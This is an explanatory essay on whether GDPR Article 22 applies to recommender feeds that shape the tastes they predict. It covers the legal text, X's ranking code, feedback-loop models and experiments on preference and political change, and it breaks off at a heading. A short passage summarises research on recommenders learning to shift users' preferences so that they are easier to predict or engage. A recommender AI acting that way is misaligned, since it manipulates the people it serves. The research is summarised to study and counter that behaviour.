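# Does GDPR Article 22 cover recommender systems that shape the preferences they predict?

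## What Article 22 says and why recommender systems raise a question about it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It also provides for human review and a right to contest the result. Recommender systems are programs that select or order what users see online, such as posts in a feed, the next video, products in a shop or job advertisements. Most large ones rank items by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy, and they learn to make these predictions from records of what users did before.

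It is unclear whether Article 22 covers recommender systems. The usual example of an Article 22 decision is the refusal of a loan after a program scores the application. The refusal has a date, the applicant knows about it, and its effect is easy to identify. In a feed, the platform makes a small selection every time the user opens the app or scrolls, and almost none of these selections matters by itself. Together they may matter a good deal, because the system learns from behaviour that its own rankings helped to produce, and over months it may change the tastes it is supposed to predict. If a user then complains that the feed has misjudged them, the prediction may still match their recorded behaviour.

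### The four paragraphs

In the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), the "data subject" is the person the data describe, and the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. On a video platform, these are normally the user and the company that runs it.

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions. These are decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, which can include profiling, and that either have legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. The phrase "similarly significantly" covers consequences that don't change a person's legal position but are about as serious, and any argument that Article 22 applies to feeds has to rely mainly on that phrase.

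Under paragraph 2, the rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller, if an EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable protections, or if the data subject has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must take suitable measures to protect people's rights. These must include "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. If the decision is based on a law instead, that law must provide the protections.

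Paragraph 4 restricts the use of the GDPR's special categories of data, which include data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The permitted decisions may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows the use for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases the controller also needs suitable safeguards. This matters for feeds because a viewing history can reveal a person's politics or health even if the person has never stated them.

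The safeguards in paragraph 3 therefore apply only to decisions that an exception already permits. If a recommendation falls outside paragraph 1, the user has no Article 22 right to a human reviewer. A recommendation that falls inside paragraph 1 is unlawful if no exception applies, even if the user can get a human review. Breaches fall in the GDPR's higher band of fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

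### Recital 71

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the articles that follow. Recital 71 accompanies Article 22 and gives two examples of a covered decision: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". It adds that a decision "may include a measure", which suggests that the term covers more than formal rulings on applications. It also lists personal preferences and interests among the things that profiling may predict.

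The recital also goes further than the article in places. Its list of safeguards includes specific information for the data subject and an explanation of the decision, neither of which appears in paragraph 3. It says that such a measure should not concern a child, which Article 22 does not say. It adds that controllers should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct the factors that make data inaccurate and prevent discriminatory effects.

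*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the GDPR's recitals as even more indeterminate than its articles, which are themselves vague in places, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice sometimes refers to the recitals in data protection cases. The Court has held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. The credit and recruitment examples therefore help a judge gauge how serious an effect must be, but they are not an exhaustive list, and the sentence about children cannot by itself ban personalised feeds for minors.

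The recital gives reasons both for and against applying Article 22 to recommender systems. It mentions preferences and interests, which are exactly what a feed predicts. But both of its examples involve a program refusing people something they asked for, which a feed rarely does. Job platforms come closest, though rejecting a candidate still differs from showing that candidate one vacancy rather than another.

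### A prohibition that nobody has to invoke

The phrase "right not to be subject to" allows two readings. It might give people something like a right to object, so that automated decisions are lawful until the person affected objects. Or it might forbid such decisions from the start, unless an exception applies.

The text gives some support to reading Article 22 as a right to object to automated decisions rather than a ban on them. The article is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of data subjects, and where the legislature wanted a ban, as in Article 9 on sensitive data, it wrote that processing "shall be prohibited". But the exception for explicit consent suggests that Article 22 is a ban too, because a controller would hardly need that exception if automated decisions were lawful until someone objected. A right to object would also protect few people, because they often do not know that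 an automated decision has been made about them.

In its December 2023 judgment on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice settled that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle and that a person does not have to invoke it individually. A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, takes the same view and connects the rule with human dignity, on the grounds that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

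This reading makes a large difference to platforms. Few users will object to a ranking, because few can tell that a different one was possible. If Article 22 applied only when a user objected, it would almost never affect a feed. Under the Court's reading, a platform whose recommendations fall within paragraph 1 needs an exception for every user before it shows them the first item, and a data protection authority can act without a complaint.

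### The rule of 1995 and the reform now under way

Legal limits on automated decisions are older than the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred certain decisions that rested only on an automated profile of a person. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to grant people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects. It applied only to processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, and its examples were performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct.

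Article 22 keeps most of this, with some changes. It covers automated processing in general, "including profiling", so it no longer requires an evaluation of the person. It adds the exception for explicit consent and the limit on sensitive data. It also adds "similarly" before "significantly", which ties the threshold more closely to the seriousness of a legal effect.

Hardly any court applied Article 15. Its weakness was partly that of the whole directive, which suffered from poor enforcement and compliance, according to Hoofnagle and colleagues. Fines were too small to worry a large company. When the French authority fined Facebook in 2017 for tracking users for advertising, the most it could impose was €150,000. The GDPR therefore inherited a rule with almost no case law. The Court's first judgment on Article 22, SCHUFA, came more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. As a result,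 arguments about feeds rely heavily on the text, guidance from regulators and a few rulings about other things.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposed version dropped the language of a right and provided instead that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be" based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the exceptions applies. The words "only where" still rule out everything else, so the change may be smaller than it first appears, but it would turn a protection for individuals into a list of permissions for controllers.

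The member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, were not persuaded by the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that appeared to remove them, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's later compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, rewords the article but returns to a right not to be subject to such decisions and introduces the exceptions with "unless". MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft report by two European Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed.

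The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The 2016 wording remains the law until the two institutions agree.

### Profiling is common, Article 22 decisions are not

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict aspects such as their personal preferences, interests and behaviour.

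Most personalised recommendation clearly meets this definition. For example, a system that uses someone's viewing history to estimate how likely they are to finish a cooking video is predicting their interests and behaviour from personal data. A list of the day's most-read articles that is the same for everyone falls outside the definition, as does a purely chronological feed of the accounts a user follows, because neither evaluates the user.

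But profiling alone does not trigger Article 22. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes profiling as data processing that develops profiles, which someone can then use to make decisions about people. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes the same distinction between profiling and decisions in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, its guidance on the UK GDPR. It explains that profiling can be part of an automated decision, but that the additional rules of Article 22 protect people only where a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

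Profiling and automated decision-making overlap, but either can occur without the other. A shop that infers a customer's taste for hiking and emails them a voucher for boots has profiled them, but nobody would call the voucher an Article 22 decision. A speeding fine that a computer issues from a camera reading is an automated decision with legal effects, made without evaluating the driver's personality or habits. Profiling that falls outside Article 22 is still subject to the rest of the GDPR, including the general right to object in Article 21.

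### The questions in order

A court deciding whether Article 22 covers a recommender system would have to answer five questions, and a "no" to any of the first three would mean that the system is not covered.

1. **Is there a decision?** The GDPR does not define the word. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses it for any output of an algorithm, so that a spam filter "decides" about each email. In that sense every ranking is a decision. A narrower sense would require something that settles a matter for a particular person.
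2. **Is it solely automated?** No employee picks the next video for an individual user. Employees do choose what the system optimises and write the rules that demote some kinds of content, and the platform could argue that this is human involvement.
3. **Is the effect legal or similarly significant?** For a single recommendation the answer is nearly always no. The argument for coverage has to rest on special cases, such as job advertisements, or on what many recommendations do to a person over time.
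4. **Does an exception apply?** The platform would probably claim that personalisation is necessary for its contract with the user, or that the user explicitly consented to it.
5. **What do the safeguards then require?** Somebody would have to work out what a human reviewer of a feed should look at, and what a user who contests a feed is contesting.

These questions are connected, because their answers depend on what counts as the decision. If the decision is one ranking, produced for one user at one moment, it is easy to identify and plainly automated, but its effect is trivial. A year of recommendations, treated as a single decision, may have a serious effect, but it is hard to identify anything that the platform decided, and the user's own clicks influence every step. An argument for coverage is therefore inconsistent if it uses the single ranking to answer the first question and the whole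 year to answer the third.

Small decisions can add up to large effects. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of automated pricing under which certain groups consistently pay more. A court might also treat the platform's standing policy for ranking a user's feed as the decision, and each screen of posts as an application of it. That would be a new step in the case law, but it has some support in Recital 71, which counts a "measure" as a decision. The court would also need evidence that the accumulated effect exists and that the ranking produced it, rather than the user's own developing taste.

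## How a recommender changes the data it learns from

Researchers call it a feedback loop when a recommender system learns from behaviour that its own rankings helped to produce. The loop may change a user's taste or only the log of the user's behaviour, and the log can look much the same in both cases.

### One cycle of the For You feed on X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow one cycle of a working system in some detail. X (2026) describes the stages in the notes to its 15 May 2026 release.

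When a user opens the feed, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts using two components. Thunder supplies recent posts from the accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

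Phoenix also does the ranking. For this it uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. For every remaining post, the network predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, linger on it, follow its author, mark it "not interested", report it and so on. The May notes list 15 such actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

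$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight X has given that action. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X says it removed every hand-written feature from the system, so the network has to learn what is relevant to a user from what they have engaged with before.

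X published the working weights on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of real likes and reports, as X explained the next day to correct some readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

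Suppose the network gives post P a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". With the August weights, and leaving out all other actions, P scores 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.043 = 0.057. Post Q has a 6% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same 0.1% chance of "not interested". It scores 0.030 + 0.150 − 0.043 = 0.137 and ranks above P. If X had given replies the same weight as likes, P would rank first, so the order depends on what X chose to reward as well as on what the user is likely to do.

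X has changed the weights several times since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post written after 24 November, the commentator Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. The penalty has grown in absolute terms, but it now equals about 79 likes, down from about 86. Mick also counts 31 scores and describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, which would stop predicted replies from counting. One switch for those labels is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that they are active. Further changes may follow. Elon Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

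After scoring posts, the system makes some adjustments that work against narrowing. In the August code, repeated posts by one author lose up to three quarters of their score, and a further step reorders the feed so that adjacent posts differ more. The system also raises some new posts from small accounts to around 15th place. A simple model of the loop omits these adjustments and may overstate how fast a real feed narrows. Another adjustment favours accounts the user already follows by reducing the scores of posts from other accounts by 25%.

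The user's reactions to the feed then affect later predictions in two ways. The next time the user opens the app, Phoenix predicts from a history that already includes their latest likes and replies, without any retraining. More slowly, retraining changes the network's parameters to fit newer logs from many users. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. The feed therefore affects which likes and dislikes the system can learn from.

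X said it wanted to let people find out "why they see particular content", according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. The code only partly achieves this. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, X's product head, says it includes the central code that retrieves posts and ranks them for a particular user. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* criticized an earlier release for leaving out the training data and the final model. The August release added the training code, but with synthetic data for experiments instead of real users' logs. An outsider can now see the weight given to a reply but cannot work out why the network predicts a 3% chance of replying for one user and 0.2% for another.

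It is also impossible to tell a weight's long-run effect from the formula. The code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that the posts' reach could have grown by a factor of less than two or more than four, because a score affects reach through the feedback loop between users and the algorithm.

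### The record, the taste and the self-description

Suppose a feed starts showing someone more cycling videos. Their behavioural record, the stored log of what they clicked and watched, will soon contain more cycling simply because there was more of it to click on. But given a free choice between a cycling video and a cooking video, they might still choose as they did before.

A preference shift is a change in that choice. After months of cycling videos, the person picks cycling over cooking when both are equally easy to reach. They would not have done so without the feed. They may have learned to follow the sport, or just grown used to it.

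A person's description of themselves can change separately from their tastes. They may tick "cycling" in the app's list of interests because the app suggested it, or conclude from their feed that they are a cycling fan, without enjoying cycling videos any more than before. People's tastes also change while their list of interests stays as it was when they signed up. X's recommender uses these self-descriptions as inputs too, since it fetches the topics and accounts a user follows before it looks for posts.

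In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang and colleagues separate exposure from taste by defining two popular terms precisely. In their usage, a "filter bubble" is a system's selection of limited content for its users, and an "echo chamber" is the reinforcement of a user's interest, in either direction, through repeated exposure. A user can be in a filter bubble without being in an echo chamber. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a simulation, with one score for the system's estimate of how relevant an item is to a user and another for the user's own preference, which governs the choices they make without a recommendation. Neither distinction covers what people say about themselves.

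Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people care about, even without a feedback loop. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* describes research that measures the gap between what people value and what feeds amplify.

### A user who likes two topics equally

A user's click record can differ from their taste. For example, a user likes topics A and B equally and clicks on half of the posts they see about either. By chance, the share $s$ of first-round posts about A is 60%. Since the user clicks at the same rate on both topics, 60% of the clicks also go to A.

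The system treats those clicks as a sign of interest and sets the next round's share by the rule

$$s' = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

The first step gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The squares represent a ranker that favours the leading topic more than in proportion to its lead, which can easily happen when a system sorts by score and shows only the top of the list. Without the squares, the share would stay at 60%.

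In one version of the example, the user's taste never changes. In another, the feed follows the same path, but after each round the user's taste moves a tenth of the way towards that round's share of A.

| Round | A's share of posts shown | A's share of clicks, taste fixed | Fixed taste for A | Moving taste for A, after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 69% | 69% | 50% | 53% |
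| 3 | 84% | 84% | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 50% | 60% |

If the user's taste is fixed, the latest record shows them choosing A 96% of the time, although they like B just as much. Pooling the clicks from all four rounds would still give 77%. The record favours A only because the first round happened to. If that round had contained 40% A, the same user would have ended with a record of 4% A.

If the feed changes the user's taste, three different figures could describe their preference for A. Topic A makes up 96% of the feed and roughly the same share of the clicks (about 97% of the last round's clicks if the growing taste for A also raised the click rate on A). The user's present taste for A is 60%, and it was 50% before the feed began to influence it. Their self-description may also still be at 50% if they ticked both topics when they joined and never returned to the settings. Anyone asked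 to correct this feed would have to decide which figure to use.

The rate of a tenth is an assumption. Taste would end at 85% if it moved half of the way each round, but at 51% if it moved a hundredth of the way. The record looks almost the same in each case, so the platform cannot infer the rate from the share of clicks alone.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the theory for this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Standard machine learning assumes that the distribution of the data is the same whichever model is in use, but in performative prediction it depends on the model. The distribution that arises while a model with parameters $\theta$ is deployed is written $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$.

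Perdomo and colleagues then define a performatively stable model. Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss, meaning its error, on a data point $z$. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is stable if

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})} \, \ell(z;\theta)$$

The platform deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and looks for the model that best fits those data. If the search returns the model already in use, that model is stable. Retraining it again changes nothing, because it is already the best fit for the behavior its own use produces.

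The usual way to find a stable model is to deploy, collect data, retrain and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved conditions under which this procedure converges to a stable point with nearly minimal loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the definitions to neural networks by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a very broad class of learning methods reaches stability. A method qualifies if its average loss per round eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The paper gives recommender systems as a natural case, since platforms train new models on data that earlier models influenced, and its result means that a platform can reach a stable point without aiming for one.

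The two-topic example fits this framework. Suppose the model's only parameter is its forecast of A's share of clicks, the system sets the feed from that forecast by the squared rule, and the user's taste stays fixed at 50%. Retraining then leaves the forecast unchanged only at 0%, 50% and 100%. A 50% forecast matches the user's taste, but even a small deviation from it grows with each round of retraining until the feed is almost entirely one topic.

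Suppose the platform measures error at these points as the squared difference between the forecast and each click, counting a click on A as 1 and a click on B as 0. At 50% the average error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example, because the user is equally likely to click on either topic. At 0% or 100% the error is zero, because the feed contains only one topic and every click matches the forecast. A platform that judged its models by this measure would prefer either extreme to the 50% forecast, which matches what the user likes.

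*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns in general terms against treating stability as a sign of quality. It compares stable models with optimal ones, which have the lowest loss on the data they bring about. In one of its examples, where the data respond fairly strongly to the model, methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest such loss. But optimality would not help the user who likes A and B equally, since in that example the optimal models are the two extremes. Stability and optimality are both defined by prediction error, without reference to the user's original taste.

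Engineers can slow this process. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version of repeated retraining that adds a penalty to prevent large changes between successive models. It also reports a concern that such methods may favour models with less variable data, which can increase bias. Data from a feed that shows a user only topic A is an extreme case.

### Models in which taste moves too

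Jiang and colleagues model a user's interest in an item as a quantity that changes after each recommendation. They call the feedback loop between recommendations and interest degenerate if the interest moves to an extreme. They derive sufficient conditions for this under several assumptions about how people react, then simulate the loop on synthetic data with several standard algorithms that learn by trial and error.

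The two-topic user whose taste moves is heading the same way. If the feed stays close to 100% A for ten more rounds, the user's taste for A rises from 60% to about 86%. The gap between the record and the taste shrinks from 36 points after the fourth round to about 14. The record has become more accurate only because the user has changed.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether a system could learn to cause such changes because they improve its results. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A system can score well by predicting users better or by making them easier to predict. In the paper's simulations of content recommendation, a learner trained in the ordinary way could leave the second option unused until the researchers added an outer process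 that selected among learners by their results. That process could then reward learners that changed their users. One remedy the researchers tested was to swap learners between groups of users, so that no learner benefited from a shift it had caused.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) examines systems trained to maximise long-term engagement, which have a direct incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. It proposes that designers estimate these shifts before deployment, using a model of preference change learned from past interactions, and penalise shifts outside a range they consider safe. Designers could, for example, base that range on how users' tastes would have developed without interference from the system. In simulation, recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still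 produced engagement.

X's published formula adds up predictions about a single post and has no term for the user's future taste. If X's feed shifts preferences, the formula is not evidence that the ranker is optimized to shift them. An incentive to do so could still come from outside the formula, for example if engineers try several versions and keep the one whose users spend the most time on the app after three months. That would resemble the outer process in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulations, with people doing the selecting.

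Recent models predict different outcomes for the loop, partly because they describe different products. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reports a 2021 result in which a recommender that matched content to a user's opinions made those opinions more extreme. The extreme opinions led to more engagement, which sped up the process. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) gives simulated users more control. They use their current opinions to decide whether to consume each recommendation, and they try to limit how far those opinions drift.

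Feedback loops may work differently in online shops than in social feeds. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses Amazon purchase data to simulate recommenders that retrain periodically. As the loop ran, individual shoppers bought a wider range of things, but diversity across all shoppers fell and demand concentrated on a few popular items. With some recommenders, people's purchases also became more alike. These results conflict with the two-topic example's assumption that a loop always narrows what each person sees. A user whose feed has grown more varied may still have been steered towards the same bestsellers as everyone else.

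All of these are simulations in which the modeller decides how taste responds to exposure. They show what would happen if people responded that way. Experiments are needed to test whether people do, and how strongly.

### Why accurate predictions don't reveal where a taste came from

A platform might answer a complaint about its feed by pointing out that its predictions are accurate. If the system predicts that a user will choose A and the user does, it seems to have learned what the user likes.

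A recommender can predict clicks accurately without having discovered a preference that was already there. For example, two users may like A and B equally, but one starts with 60% A and the other with 40% A. After four rounds, a system that always predicts a click on A for the first user and on B for the second is right about 96% of the time for both, even though neither user preferred A or B at the start.

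A predictor can pass more demanding tests of accuracy and still have helped cause the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that are "computationally indistinguishable" from the true outcomes. This means, roughly, that no efficient test of the kind the paper considers could tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones.

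The example uses a crude system that counts clicks instead of clicks per post shown. X's network, for instance, predicts how likely a user is to act on a given post, not the share of all clicks that go to a topic. Counting clicks per post shown removes the error, at least in the record. If the fourth round has 1,000 posts, about 962 are about A and 38 about B. A user with a fixed taste clicks on about 481 of the A posts and 19 of the B posts, which is half of the posts shown on each topic.

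This correction needs an accurate log of what the system showed, and it becomes less reliable as the feed narrows. With only 38 posts about B, chance alone could easily move the measured click rate from 50% to 40% or 60%. If the system stops showing B, it gets no new click data on it.

If a user's taste has moved, the correction would find their current preference of about 60% for A, but not that it used to be 50% or that the feed caused the change. A platform could find out by measuring users' tastes before it starts to personalise, or by randomly giving similar users different feeds and comparing what they later choose on equal terms. Without such a comparison, the platform cannot use its accuracy to show that it left a user's taste alone, nor can the user prove otherwise just by pointing to a feedback loop.

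## What experiments show about changed preferences and self-descriptions

Several research teams have randomly given people different recommendations and measured the effect on their ratings, behaviour, political attitudes or descriptions of themselves. Each of these changed in at least one experiment, usually by a small amount, and one often changed without the others.

### Ratings move towards the prediction

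Some services show a predicted rating beside each film or programme to estimate how much the user will like it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, tested whether seeing this prediction influences the rating the user later gives. In laboratory experiments, they showed people altered predictions for television programmes and asked for a rating immediately after viewing. People who had seen a higher prediction gave higher ratings, and the effect grew in proportion to the alteration. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating the last number they had seen.

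*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by the same four researchers, compared ways of displaying the prediction. A graphic display biased ratings less than a number did, according to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020), and the bias was stronger when people gave their own rating on the same kind of display that had shown them the prediction. If the prediction had only changed how much people enjoyed the programme, the display they rated it on should hardly matter. Part of the effect therefore probably arises when people turn an experience into a score.

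That is enough to distort the data. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) points out that systems use these ratings both for training and for measuring accuracy. A prediction of 4.5 stars that pulls the user's rating towards 4.5 will look more accurate than it was. The follow-up work comes from the original team, so it is not an independent replication. The effect also requires users to see the prediction, and a feed like X's does not display one.

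### Behaviour changes most easily

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side.

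Compared with balanced recommendations, the one-sided recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Picking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, because more videos from one side were on offer. The participants did have preferences of their own, since all the groups watched 4 to 5 points more videos from their own side than random picking would predict. But a log of their viewing would have mixed those preferences with the effect of what the site offered, as in the example of the user who likes two topics equally.

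Personalisation also affects how much people use a service. In *For you vs. for everyone*, 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and enjoyed it less, and their self-regulation increased. Everyone had the personalised week first, so other differences between the two weeks may explain some of these changes.

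People may also change their behaviour on purpose to influence what they will see next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an online experiment with a music recommender in which participants behaved differently depending on what they had been told about how the algorithm worked and whether they would get personalised recommendations. A user who skips a song they like, because they don't want ten more like it, leaves a record that understates their taste for it. Behaviour can therefore differ from taste even when the system has an accurate log of everything it showed.

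### Political attitudes change less

In an experiment published by Guess and colleagues in 2023, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Related studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

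Liu and colleagues' video experiments had a similar result. They measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). One-sided recommendations had a significant effect in only two groups, both in the third of their four studies. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The first three studies had about 2,500 participants each, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The fourth study gave people fixed sequences of videos, some of them increasingly extreme, and did not change the overall conclusion.

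The first video affected moderates' attitudes. The estimated effects of starting with a conservative video instead of a liberal one were two or three times the smallest effect the studies could reliably detect. One-sided recommendations after that added little. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

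A more targeted change to the feed did alter how people felt about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, then moved them up or down in participants' feeds without removing any. Northeastern University reports that, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points among people who saw fewer of these posts and cooled by about two points among those who saw more. The order of posts can therefore affect feelings within days, but because the researchers chose that order, the result does not show what X's own ranking does.

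### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a chronological feed and the algorithmic "For you" feed. They recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the chronological feed and many more had used the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

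The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
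| Held negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

None of the differences from switching off is statistically significant. All the differences from switching on are significant except the one for activist accounts, which narrowly misses the usual threshold.

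On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to roughly the 55th percentile. Switching off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off comparison had about three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the difference. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

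The researchers explain the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off partly by the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed. Some users then followed conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, people who had moved to the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off at that point would have left them with a chronological feed that the algorithm had already influenced. These figures come from the smaller group who installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds.

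The accounts a user follows are also among the self-descriptions that X's recommender takes as inputs. If a user follows an account because of the ranking, that follow can influence later rankings even if the user never looks at the account's posts again.

This may help explain why the Meta experiment found no political effects. Its participants had already used the ranked feeds, so the researchers were testing whether removing the algorithm would reverse its effects. Those effects could have persisted through the accounts people followed. Experiments in which people leave a platform also cut them off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 study. A similar experiment in 2020 found a reduction in self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in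 advance.

The evidence that the effects last is indirect, because nobody switched the same people to the algorithmic feed and then back. The two groups also already differed, since choosing the chronological feed took some effort. Its users were somewhat older and more educated, and more of them read news on X. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control. The evidence for lasting changes is therefore better for followed accounts than for opinions. X has rebuilt its ranking system since 2023, and the present one may have different effects.

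### Adverts as descriptions of the user

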